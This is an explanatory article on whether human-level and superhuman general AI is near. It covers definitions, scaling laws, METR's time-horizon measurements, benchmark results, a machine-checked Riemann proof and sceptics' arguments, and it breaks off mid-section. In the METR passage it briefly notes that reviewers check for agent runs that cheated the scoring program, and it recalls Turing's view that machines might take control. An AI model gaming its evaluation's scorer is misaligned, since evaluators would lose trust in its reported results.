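# General-purpose AI that exceeds human intelligence: whether it is near, and why its effects would reach beyond any one sector

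## What would it mean for an AI to match or exceed human intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that performs most intellectual tasks at least as well as a typical person. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people, including large groups of experts, in almost every field. No standards body defines either term. Companies, researchers and forecasters use different thresholds, which accounts for a fair part of the disagreement over whether AGI is near.

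Narrow AI does one kind of task. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, for example, predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from the sequence of its building blocks. A large language model such as OpenAI's GPT-5 drafts letters, writes software, translates and works through mathematical problems without needing a separate design for each task, though its performance is uneven.

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. Each is a neural network, in effect a mathematical formula with a vast number of adjustable settings. Developers train these networks in two broad phases. In the first, the network processes an enormous amount of text, and often images, and predicts each next fragment. After every batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the settings slightly to make later predictions more accurate. In the second, developers train the network further on examples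 of good answers, people's ratings of its replies, and problems whose solutions a computer can check.

An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps with little human input. Engineers build one by connecting a model to software that carries out the actions the model proposes, such as running a program or opening a web page, and returns the results so the model can choose its next action. This software makes it harder to judge how intelligent the model itself is. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) compares the problem to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator. The paper still proposes testing the whole system, because developers often do not disclose its inner workings and because people will use it with the tools attached.

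### Early history

The idea that machines might overtake people came before any machine that made it plausible. In a 1951 lecture, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, the British mathematician Alan Turing expected thinking machines, once they existed, to soon surpass human abilities and at some stage to take control. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good concluded that such a machine could design better machines.

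In his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge forecast that humans would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He added that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years ended in 2023, but 2030 has not yet passed. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Such an intellect might think as people do but much faster, combine many lesser minds, or think better than people do.

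Burnell and colleagues trace the term "AGI" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that rival the human brain and can serve in essentially any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, came up with the same term independently in 2001 when he suggested a title for a colleague's book. Good and Vinge had written about machines that surpass people, while the newer term emphasized the breadth of a machine's abilities.

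### Definitions of AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Economic value is easy to measure against, but *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) argues that some abilities that belong to intelligence, such as artistic creativity and emotional understanding, may have no well-defined price. It also points out that a system produces economic value only once somebody deploys it, so a legal obstacle could keep a capable system from counting as AGI. Economic value is also a poor sign of generality. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the iPhone, which has earned billions but is not intelligent.

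The *Levels of AGI* scheme replaces the single threshold with a grid. Its axes are performance, meaning how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, meaning how wide a range of tasks it does that well. A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults and an "Expert" system the 90th. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises the next two levels as the 99th percentile and above every human. Each level has a narrow and a general version. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, is narrow AI at the 99th-percentile level. In 2023 Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT at the lowest general level, "Emerging AGI", which is about equal to an unskilled person. They regard "Competent AGI" as the closest match for most other definitions of AGI. The scheme rates what a system can do and does not require consciousness or a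 body.

Morris and colleagues measure each skill only against adults who have it, so English writing is compared with that of people fluent in English and, by the same logic, programming with that of programmers. This sets a higher bar than it appears to, because nobody has most skills, and few people would reach the median on most tasks measured this way. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that no fixed procedure governs changes to the levels or the choice of tests, which remain tied to Google DeepMind, a company that builds such systems.

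Hendrycks and colleagues, a group of 33 that includes the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the prominent sceptic Gary Marcus, define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, they adapted the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built up over a century by studying how scores on different tests vary together. They chose ten broad abilities worth ten points each and divided those points among narrower abilities. For storing new memories, for example, an AI can earn four points for linking unrelated items, three for retaining stories and events, and three for exact recall.

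Graders can then pose the tasks by hand, much as a psychologist would. One question, meant to test whether a model invents facts, is about Napoleon's key strategy in his South African campaign, which never took place. The results for two OpenAI models are below.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
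| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The individual scores in the column are more informative than their total. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could have a total of 90 with a zero for memory storage, and still have a kind of amnesia. They also acknowledge that weighting the scores equally is only one reasonable choice. In August 2026 their website still listed only these two models, so the 57% total describes a system from 2025, not today's most advanced systems.

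Forecasters also use other thresholds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, collects several. "High-level machine intelligence" has meant machines that can carry out most human professions as well as a typical person, but also machines that outperform people at every task, a much harder standard. Another threshold is AI that matches the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. "Transformative AI" means AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, a definition that doesn't compare AI with people.

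A test can give "human-level" a definite meaning by specifying which people an AI is compared with and under what conditions. Burnell and colleagues, for instance, propose comparing AI with a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, and giving both the same instructions and tools. A different sample could produce a different verdict. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no fixed meaning, because people differ enormously in education, culture and access to tools, and because no human is general in a strict sense, since human skill is an adaptation to a small range of circumstances. These objections count more against loose uses of the term than against tests that define the comparison.

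### A measure that leaves people out

In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published a definition of intelligence that makes no reference to humans:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that picks the next action from everything that has happened so far. $\mu$ is an environment, such as a game, a maze or a job, which returns an observation and a reward after each action. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$, which is at most 1. $K(\mu)$, the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves with every extra bit. A 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024, and a 20-bit environment has a weight of about a millionth. The sum $\Upsilon(\pi)$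 is the agent's intelligence.

A specialist system like AlphaGo earns reward in only a tiny fraction of the environments in $E$, so it scores poorly. An agent that can work out the rules of unfamiliar environments scores well, whatever it is made of. Nobody can calculate the score, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for an arbitrary environment. The weights also depend on the choice of programming language, and most environments in $E$ are of no interest to anybody. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) therefore does not use the measure literally. It keeps the idea of a continuum of intelligence, on which the human level is one region among others and has no special status.

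### The bar for superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind and including Legg and Hutter, use "AGI" for a system that roughly matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. They use "superintelligence" for a system that outperforms an entire research field or a large corporation, and not only individual experts. Such a system would reliably do better than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years, and would need perhaps a tenth of the time.

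The human team in this thought experiment has only the technology of 2010. Fixing the date keeps the standard constant, since people with better tools are more capable, and a team with unlimited tools could always match a superintelligence by building one first. The definition leaves a wide intermediate range in which a system might equal human experts in every field without surpassing them. It also does not imply unlimited power, since physics and the difficulty of some computations limit any machine.

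### Jaggedness

Comparing AI with human intelligence is harder because machine abilities do not rise together. Frontier models can perform at expert level on hard problems and fail at tasks that most people find easy, a pattern researchers call jaggedness. An early demonstration was a 2023 field experiment in which AI substantially improved management consultants' performance on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. According to *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), jaggedness causes trouble in practice because the errors are local and hard to predict. A small change of wording can turn a correct answer into a confident wrong one, so a model's good average performance is a weak guide to whether its next answer will be right. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* that evaluators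 should measure this unevenness itself.

Missing memory accounts for some of this. GPT-5 scored zero for storing memories, meaning that it did not keep what it learned from one session to the next. Users can work around this by supplying the background again each session, and can compensate for faulty recall with a search engine. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they make systems look more general than they are. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) stresses that systems also lack the ability to monitor their own work and recover from mistakes. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and never repairs an error will complete a 100-step task only about 37% of the time. A person who makes more mistakes at each step but notices and corrects them may well do better.

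Jaggedness also explains why informed people disagree on whether AGI already exists. Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, reports a *Nature* article in which Eddy Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argue that by any reasonable criteria human-level machine intelligence has arrived. They take general intelligence to mean breadth with depth, not perfection. They object to requiring that a machine do almost everything humans can do, because it would then have to match a composite expert whom no living person matches. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, argues the other side, citing failures on tasks that run for days and weakness at novel research and at leading a company. The research gap has narrowed, at least in mathematics. Genewein and colleagues mention hundreds of AI-generated manuscripts from a single batch, many with proofs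 that a computer can check. The two sides largely agree on what the machines do, but disagree on how many gaps a general intelligence may have.

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner notes that if AI had advanced smoothly, like a child moving up through school, it might have met every definition of AGI at about the same time. Instead, serious people announced AGI in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still placed it a decade or more away. In a 2024 interview quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time. The first system to meet a broad definition will already be superhuman at many tasks, because it will meet the definition only once its weakest abilities are good enough. It may also be that AI never matches the full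 range of human abilities. In One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*, the management scholar Ethan Mollick considers a future in which AI grows extremely capable but still cannot do some things that people do, because it lacks lasting memory.

### Capability, use and social change

Even people who agree on a definition of AGI could mean three different events by its "arrival", which Sarma and colleagues distinguish. The first is when a system has the capability, probably inside the company that built it. The second is deployment, when widely used products or ordinary workflows incorporate that capability. The third is the start of social change, when the effects on productivity, employment, national security or relations between states are large enough to measure. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both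 be right.

It is unclear how far apart the events would be. Productivity across American manufacturing rose only two to four decades after factories adopted electricity. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. But many people can use a technology long before it changes output or employment. Sarma and colleagues add that sufficiently capable AI, unlike electricity, might help with its own deployment.

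The distinction affects when a government needs to act. Governments can adjust policy on jobs and schools as economic evidence comes in. They have less time to put safety measures in place, because a system that can attack power grids or design a dangerous pathogen may do harm while few people have access to it, even if it doesn't meet any of the definitions of AGI.

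## Why do some researchers expect human-level general AI soon?

Some forecasters, including leaders of frontier AI companies, expect AGI within one to four years, as Sarma and colleagues noted in early 2026. Nobody has a finished design for AGI, so they argue from trends, and the argument needs four premises:

1. The inputs to AI development, mainly computation and better algorithms, will keep growing quickly.
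2. AI's abilities rise as those inputs grow.
3. The abilities are general, so progress on the tasks that researchers measure comes with progress on most other intellectual work.
4. No barrier stands between today's systems and the human level.

The evidence is good for the past growth of inputs and for their link with test scores. It is much thinner for generality.

### Growth in effective compute

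Compute is the amount of computation used to train or run AI. It grows because companies spend more on it and because better chips provide more computation per dollar. Improved algorithms also produce better results from the same amount of compute. Effective compute is compute adjusted for these improvements.

Genewein and colleagues estimate that hardware improves about 1.5 times a year, investment grows 2.5 times and algorithms become 3 times as efficient. The gains compound, so effective compute grows each year by a factor of

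$$1.5 \times 2.5 \times 3 = 11.25$$

Hardware and investment alone multiply compute by 3.75 a year, close to the roughly fourfold yearly growth in compute used for the largest training runs over the past decade. Genewein and colleagues round the product of all the factors down to 10 a year. At that rate, effective compute grows a thousandfold in three years.

The hardware figure is the most secure, with six decades of data behind it, but hardware contributes least to growth. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors add up, it supplies about 17% of the growth, compared with 38% from investment and 45% from algorithms. Investment has grown 2.5 times a year for only about a decade and can't keep up that pace for long, because five more years would make annual spending almost a hundred times as large. If spending stayed level, hardware and algorithms would still multiply effective compute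 by 4.5 each year.

Algorithmic progress is harder to measure. One approach takes an old result, such as the accuracy that the image-recognition system AlexNet reached in 2012, and tracks how much computation later methods need to match it. That amount has fallen about threefold a year. Studies of language models cover fewer years and find similar or faster gains. A comparison across many benchmarks gives about sixfold, which would raise the yearly total from 4.5 to 22.5. This fivefold difference only about halves the time needed for a thousandfold increase, from 4.6 years to 2.2.

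Genewein and colleagues think the growth might continue without a major obstacle until at least the end of the decade, but they consider it just as possible that the current approach will reach its limits by then.

### What scaling laws predict

More compute matters only if it makes models better. The most regular evidence that it does comes from scaling laws, which relate a model's prediction error to its size, its training data and its compute. A common form is

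$$L(C) = E + aC^{-b}$$

$L$ is the average error when the model predicts the next fragment of text, and $C$ is the training compute. $E$ is the error that no amount of compute removes, since nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers estimate $E$, $a$ and $b$ by training a series of smaller models. They can then forecast the error of a much larger model before training it.

Kaplan and colleagues (2020) found a value of about 0.05 for $b$ in an early study that left out $E$. With that value, ten times as much compute lowers the error by 11%, and a thousand times as much lowers it by 29%. Each further cut of 11% requires another tenfold increase in compute, which is why the argument for early AGI depends so heavily on exponential growth in the inputs.

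A scaling law predicts a model's average error, which is only loosely connected to what the model can do. For example, the final figure in a page of calculation is one fragment among hundreds, so a model that starts getting it right barely lowers its average error but becomes far more useful. Scaling laws are also not guaranteed to hold outside the range in which researchers measured them. Genewein and colleagues call them highly predictive over a limited range and cite cases in which simple versions break down.

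The second premise therefore leaves open how fast ability grows as effective compute increases. If each new ability needs exponentially more effective compute, tenfold growth a year produces only steady progress, but if ability grows in proportion to effective compute, progress is exponential too. Genewein and colleagues don't think anyone can settle this in advance, which is why researchers also measure abilities directly.

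### METR's time horizons

The measurement cited most often in arguments for early AGI is the time horizon reported by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can. They have about five years' experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. An agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated the scoring program.

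METR fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write it is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

Here $p(t)$ is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a person time $t$, $h$ is the 50% time horizon (the task length at which that chance is one half), and $k$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With $k = 1$, an agent with a 16-hour horizon would complete 80% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview roughly fits this pattern. METR put its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, and Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives its 80% horizon as 4 hours.

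A two-hour horizon refers to how long a task takes people, not how long an agent works alone. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers, who would need longer than somebody who already knows the project.

The table shows how the 50% horizon has grown. The values up to February 2026 come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Timothy B. Lee, 2026), which took them from METR's chart. The last value comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November 2026 update that added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays the figure from the news site The Information.

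| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 (added to the chart) | 16 hours or more |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

Until the November update, METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. To estimate the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks that the agent can do and some that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR had little data to set an upper limit on its estimate for the model. The confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours.

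The human times for the long tasks were also uncertain. Version 1.1 of the suite, announced in January, had 228 tasks, of which 31 were eight hours or longer (METR, 2026). METR had timed people on only five of those 31, and the other times were estimates. The newer suite includes longer tasks, but the human times for its longest ones are also estimates, so "about a working week" is a rough figure.

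### How fast the horizon doubles

In the same January announcement, METR put the doubling time at 89 days for models since 2024. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. Most later estimates are about four months, and Faisal gives 3.6 months for the November update. The figures differ mainly because growth sped up after 2024, so trend lines that start earlier give longer doubling times.

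The choice matters a good deal. Suppose an AI has a horizon of 16 hours, and the target is a working month of 167 hours, which is a 2,000-hour year divided by twelve. The number of doublings needed is

$$\log_2(167/16) \approx 3.4$$

If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 89 days, it would reach a working month in about 10 months. That would take 14 months if it doubles every four months, and 24 months if it doubles every seven. Counting from May 2026, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, models would reach that length between March 2027 and May 2028. Even then, they would have a 50% success rate on self-contained technical tasks, which is well short of AGI.

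Effective compute that grows 11.25 times a year doubles about every 3.4 months. So each doubling of the horizon took roughly two doublings of effective compute at the older seven-month pace, and has taken about one at the recent pace.

Two re-analyses of METR's data suggest that the growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, carried the uncertainty in the human timings through the whole calculation and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%. A consistent error in the timings, though, could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to about five months of growth at four months per doubling. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, a bias the post does not test.

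Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Across 26 AIs, difficulty hardly changed between about 2 and 30 minutes and rose more or less steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the gain from GPT-4 to o1 falls in the 2-to-30-minute range, so METR's chart probably overstates progress in those years relative to later progress.

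METR found that an exponential trend fitted models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did, and it has seen no sign of a slowdown. But growth that will eventually level off also looks exponential early on, so a good fit to past data can't rule out a plateau.

### The Epoch index and two hard benchmarks

A single benchmark is a poor way to compare models of very different ability, because strong models all score near the top on easy tests and weak models all score near the bottom on hard ones. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates the difficulty of each test and the ability of each model together, which places models that took different tests on one scale.

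On an index of AI capabilities, GPT-4 scores 125.8 and GPT-5 scores 150, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The index measures how fast models improve, but it can't measure how far they are from AGI because its units have no human reference point.

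Epoch puts the pace at about 14 points a year since late 2024. Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five points go with a doubling of METR's 80% horizon. Together these imply a doubling every 4.3 months, in line with METR's own recent readings. The agreement is weaker support than it seems, since the rule comes from models that have both scores. At Anthropic the pace has risen further: METR found that the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, without a matching acceleration in training compute, and credited most of the difference to AI's help with research, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

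FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch's set of research-level mathematics problems. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026. Epoch replaced the set in June 2026 with a corrected version of 43 problems, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the corrected version, or all but one problem, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. QbitAI reported that the model later solved that problem too, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it can no longer measure improvement. The two scores come from different versions of the test, but errors in the questions can't account for a rise of that size.

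ARC-AGI-3 is closer to a test of learning. It puts a system into unfamiliar, game-like environments that people can solve, and the system has to work out the rules itself. The best frontier model scored about 0.5% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026. In September, OpenAI reported 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, but the surrounding software contributed much of that score. The foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Astra reached 99.9% with OpenAI-designed features for managing its working context, and 62.7% with the standard software that the foundation uses to compare models. The fair comparison is from 0.5% to 62.7%, still a very large gain in six months.

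### Whether the abilities are general

Progress on tests brings AGI closer only if AI also becomes more capable at other tasks. In follow-up work, METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but from very different starting points. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If horizons on the lagging tasks also doubled every four months, they would close a hundredfold gap in a little over two years. Much of the disagreement is about whether they will grow that fast.

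OpenAI has recorded how its AI agents perform on the company's own research tasks, outside benchmarks. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, the agents' success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and the autumn of 2026. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give the agents as the models improved.

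That is fast improvement from a low level. With a 40-hour horizon and $k = 1$, the curve above would give an 87% success rate on a six-hour task. The agents' success rate also varied with the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

The gap is wider on work that calls for judgement. In one task in METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch gave six models, including the two at the top of its index, real tasks from its own office, and none of the models met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

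### Mathematics and the human level

An AI that perfectly imitates human writing might never get beyond the best human writers. Training on problems with checkable answers offers a way past this possible limit, because it rewards a correct answer whether or not any person could have found it.

Mathematics is a good place to see whether this works, since computers can check not only calculations but also proofs. When a proof is written in the programming language Lean, software checks that every step follows from the rules of logic and results already proved, so a reader doesn't need to trust whoever wrote it.

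On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had developed with an internal version of Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers equals zero only at the negative even integers and at points on a single line in the complex plane. The proof runs to about 17 million lines.

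The next day the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which maintain Lean and its main library of mathematics, certified both the statement and the proof as correct. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), members of the Lean and Mathlib communities ran several independent proof checkers, two of them formally proven never to accept a false result. They used an exported copy so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors.

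Alpöge's library also covers a generalized version of the hypothesis, for Dirichlet L-functions, but the joint certificate covers only the classical hypothesis. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), another iXBT report, notes that two comparison tools confirmed that all five main theorems in the library match the mathematical statements they are meant to prove. Some additional checks were still running on 22 November.

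The Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided by early December whether to award its $1 million prize for a solution. Its rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the Fields Medal winner James Maynard, who was "super excited" by the result but found it "slightly unsatisfying". He noted that no human yet fully understands it, and Alpöge hasn't mastered all of it either.

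Other claims from 2026 have been checked less. Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* reports the status of OpenAI's fluid-flow result, and Genewein and colleagues list the rest.

| Result | Source | State of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, with an external force, can break down in finite time | OpenAI, September | Mathematicians say that it appears correct; full vetting is unfinished |
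| Hundreds of manuscripts on various problems | OpenAI, October | Many include a Lean proof; the others have no such safeguard |
| The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, on the limits of quantum speed-ups | Turturean, 2026 | Proposed proof, written in Lean |
| Refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on how long certain logic puzzles must take to solve | Claude and OpenAI, 2026 | Candidates only |

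Outside checks matter here because companies have overclaimed before. In October 2025 OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems from the collection named after the mathematician Paul Erdős. It had found existing papers that the collection's curator didn't know about, as The Decoder reported in *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Anthropic had a commercial interest too, since Alpöge's announcement came a day after the company's stock market debut, but the Lean check doesn't depend on trusting the company.

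The Riemann proof is strong evidence against a barrier at the level of human experts, at least in mathematics. Brian Conrey, a leading specialist on the hypothesis, told the news agency AFP, "I don't think any human was about to find this." Claude did not choose and solve the problem alone, since Alpöge steered the work for about six weeks and pointed it towards a promising approach. But he says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

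Much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. It works best when a computer can recognise success immediately, as Lean does for mathematical proofs, but few other kinds of work have such a checker. It may take years to learn whether a proposed research direction was a good one, and two competent managers may never agree on whether a decision was right. Developers have no comparable way to train a model past the human level on such work, which makes up a good deal of what AGI would have to do.

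## Why do others think it is far off or out of reach?

Some sceptics think AGI is impossible, however much computation anyone uses. Others accept that it is possible but think that language models are the wrong way to build it, or that tests exaggerate how close those models have come. The mildest objection is that the current approach works but will soon cost too much to continue.

### The claim that no model can capture a mind

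Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that AGI is mathematically impossible. They are materialists, so they don't appeal to a soul or anything else outside physics. They reason that a computer can reproduce a system's behaviour only if it has an adequate mathematical model of that system, and that nobody can build such a model for a complex system, such as a person living in a society. By a complex system they mean one that evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings and has no fixed set of possible states.

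The formal part of the argument uses the idea of ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long history equals the average over all possible histories:

$$\lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T} \int_0^T X(t)\,dt = E[X]$$

$X(t)$ is the quantity of interest at time $t$, and $E[X]$ is its average over every way events could have gone. Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of a process that fails this condition, a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. Across many players, average wealth grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a player who keeps going will win about half the rounds, and a win followed by a loss multiplies wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. That is a loss of about 5% a round, so the average over all players doesn't reliably predict what happens to any one of them.

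Machine learning depends on a related assumption, that the situations in which a model is used come from the same probability distribution as its training examples. If they don't, a low error in training doesn't guarantee a low error in use. Landgrebe and Smith think the assumption always fails because human life constantly produces new situations.

But a missing guarantee doesn't make success impossible. Landgrebe and Smith themselves define intelligence as the brain's ability to respond well to such situations without preparation. A brain does this without a complete model of the world, from the experience of a single life. Landgrebe and Smith would need to show why a computer's partial models must always be worse than a brain's, and the argument from ergodicity doesn't.

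They are more persuasive against two common arguments for AGI. One relies on a theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain. They point out that the right settings may exist without any training procedure finding them. The other argument is that a computer could simulate a brain particle by particle, but this would require measuring the state of roughly 10²⁶ particles. That rules out copying a brain this way, but AGI only has to perform as well as a brain.

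Landgrebe and Smith predict that models will fail tests that are constantly renewed with material absent from their training. GPT-6 Astra's score on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 counts against this prediction, although each game has fixed rules and Landgrebe and Smith are concerned with settings that have none. An agent that managed a business through months of changing conditions as well as a skilled person would refute the prediction much more clearly.

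### The claim that learning a mind takes too long

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues accept that human thought is a kind of computation and that AGI is therefore possible in principle. But they claim to prove that nobody can produce it in practice by learning from data.

In their proof, van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect records of what people do in different situations and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The task is to find a program of limited length that picks human-like behaviour noticeably more often than chance. They argue that this task is NP-hard. No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in a practical amount of time as the problem grows, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude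 that any AI built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies an error in the proof. The proof requires a learner that can handle any pattern of behaviour a computer can generate efficiently, including patterns scrambled by a cryptographic function. Human behaviour is far more orderly. For example, a person's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and the proof does not take such structure into account. If the proof were sound, the same steps would show that no machine can learn to sort the photographs in the ImageNet collection, which AlexNet did in 2012, or even to tell dark images from bright ones. The proof shows only that some patterns are unlearnable, which researchers have known since the 1980s.

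Guerzhoy doesn't claim that human behaviour is learnable, and nobody has proved that either. A repaired proof would need to describe human behaviour mathematically and show that this particular pattern is hard to learn. The theorem also sets a low bar. Language models already seem to pick human-like replies far more often than chance in written conversation, though no single system can refute a theorem about ever larger problems.

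A second reply, in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026), is that evolution, a physical process, produced human minds. If producing them is intractable, then either something astronomically unlikely happened on Earth or the whole class of problems is easier than most computer scientists believe. This is a good reason to doubt intractability in general, but evolution took billions of years across a whole planet and may have used far more computation than any company could buy.

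*The Relativity of AGI* gives a different impossibility result, that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it is an AGI. The same is true of most questions about what programs do, and engineers rely on testing instead. The result limits anyone's ability to prove that AGI has arrived, but it doesn't affect whether someone can build it.

### LeCun and world models

Guerzhoy's survey finds that many sceptical arguments, once stated precisely, are about learnability. The concern is that neural networks could represent what a human-level mind needs but might not learn it from the data they get. Yann LeCun's objection is of this kind.

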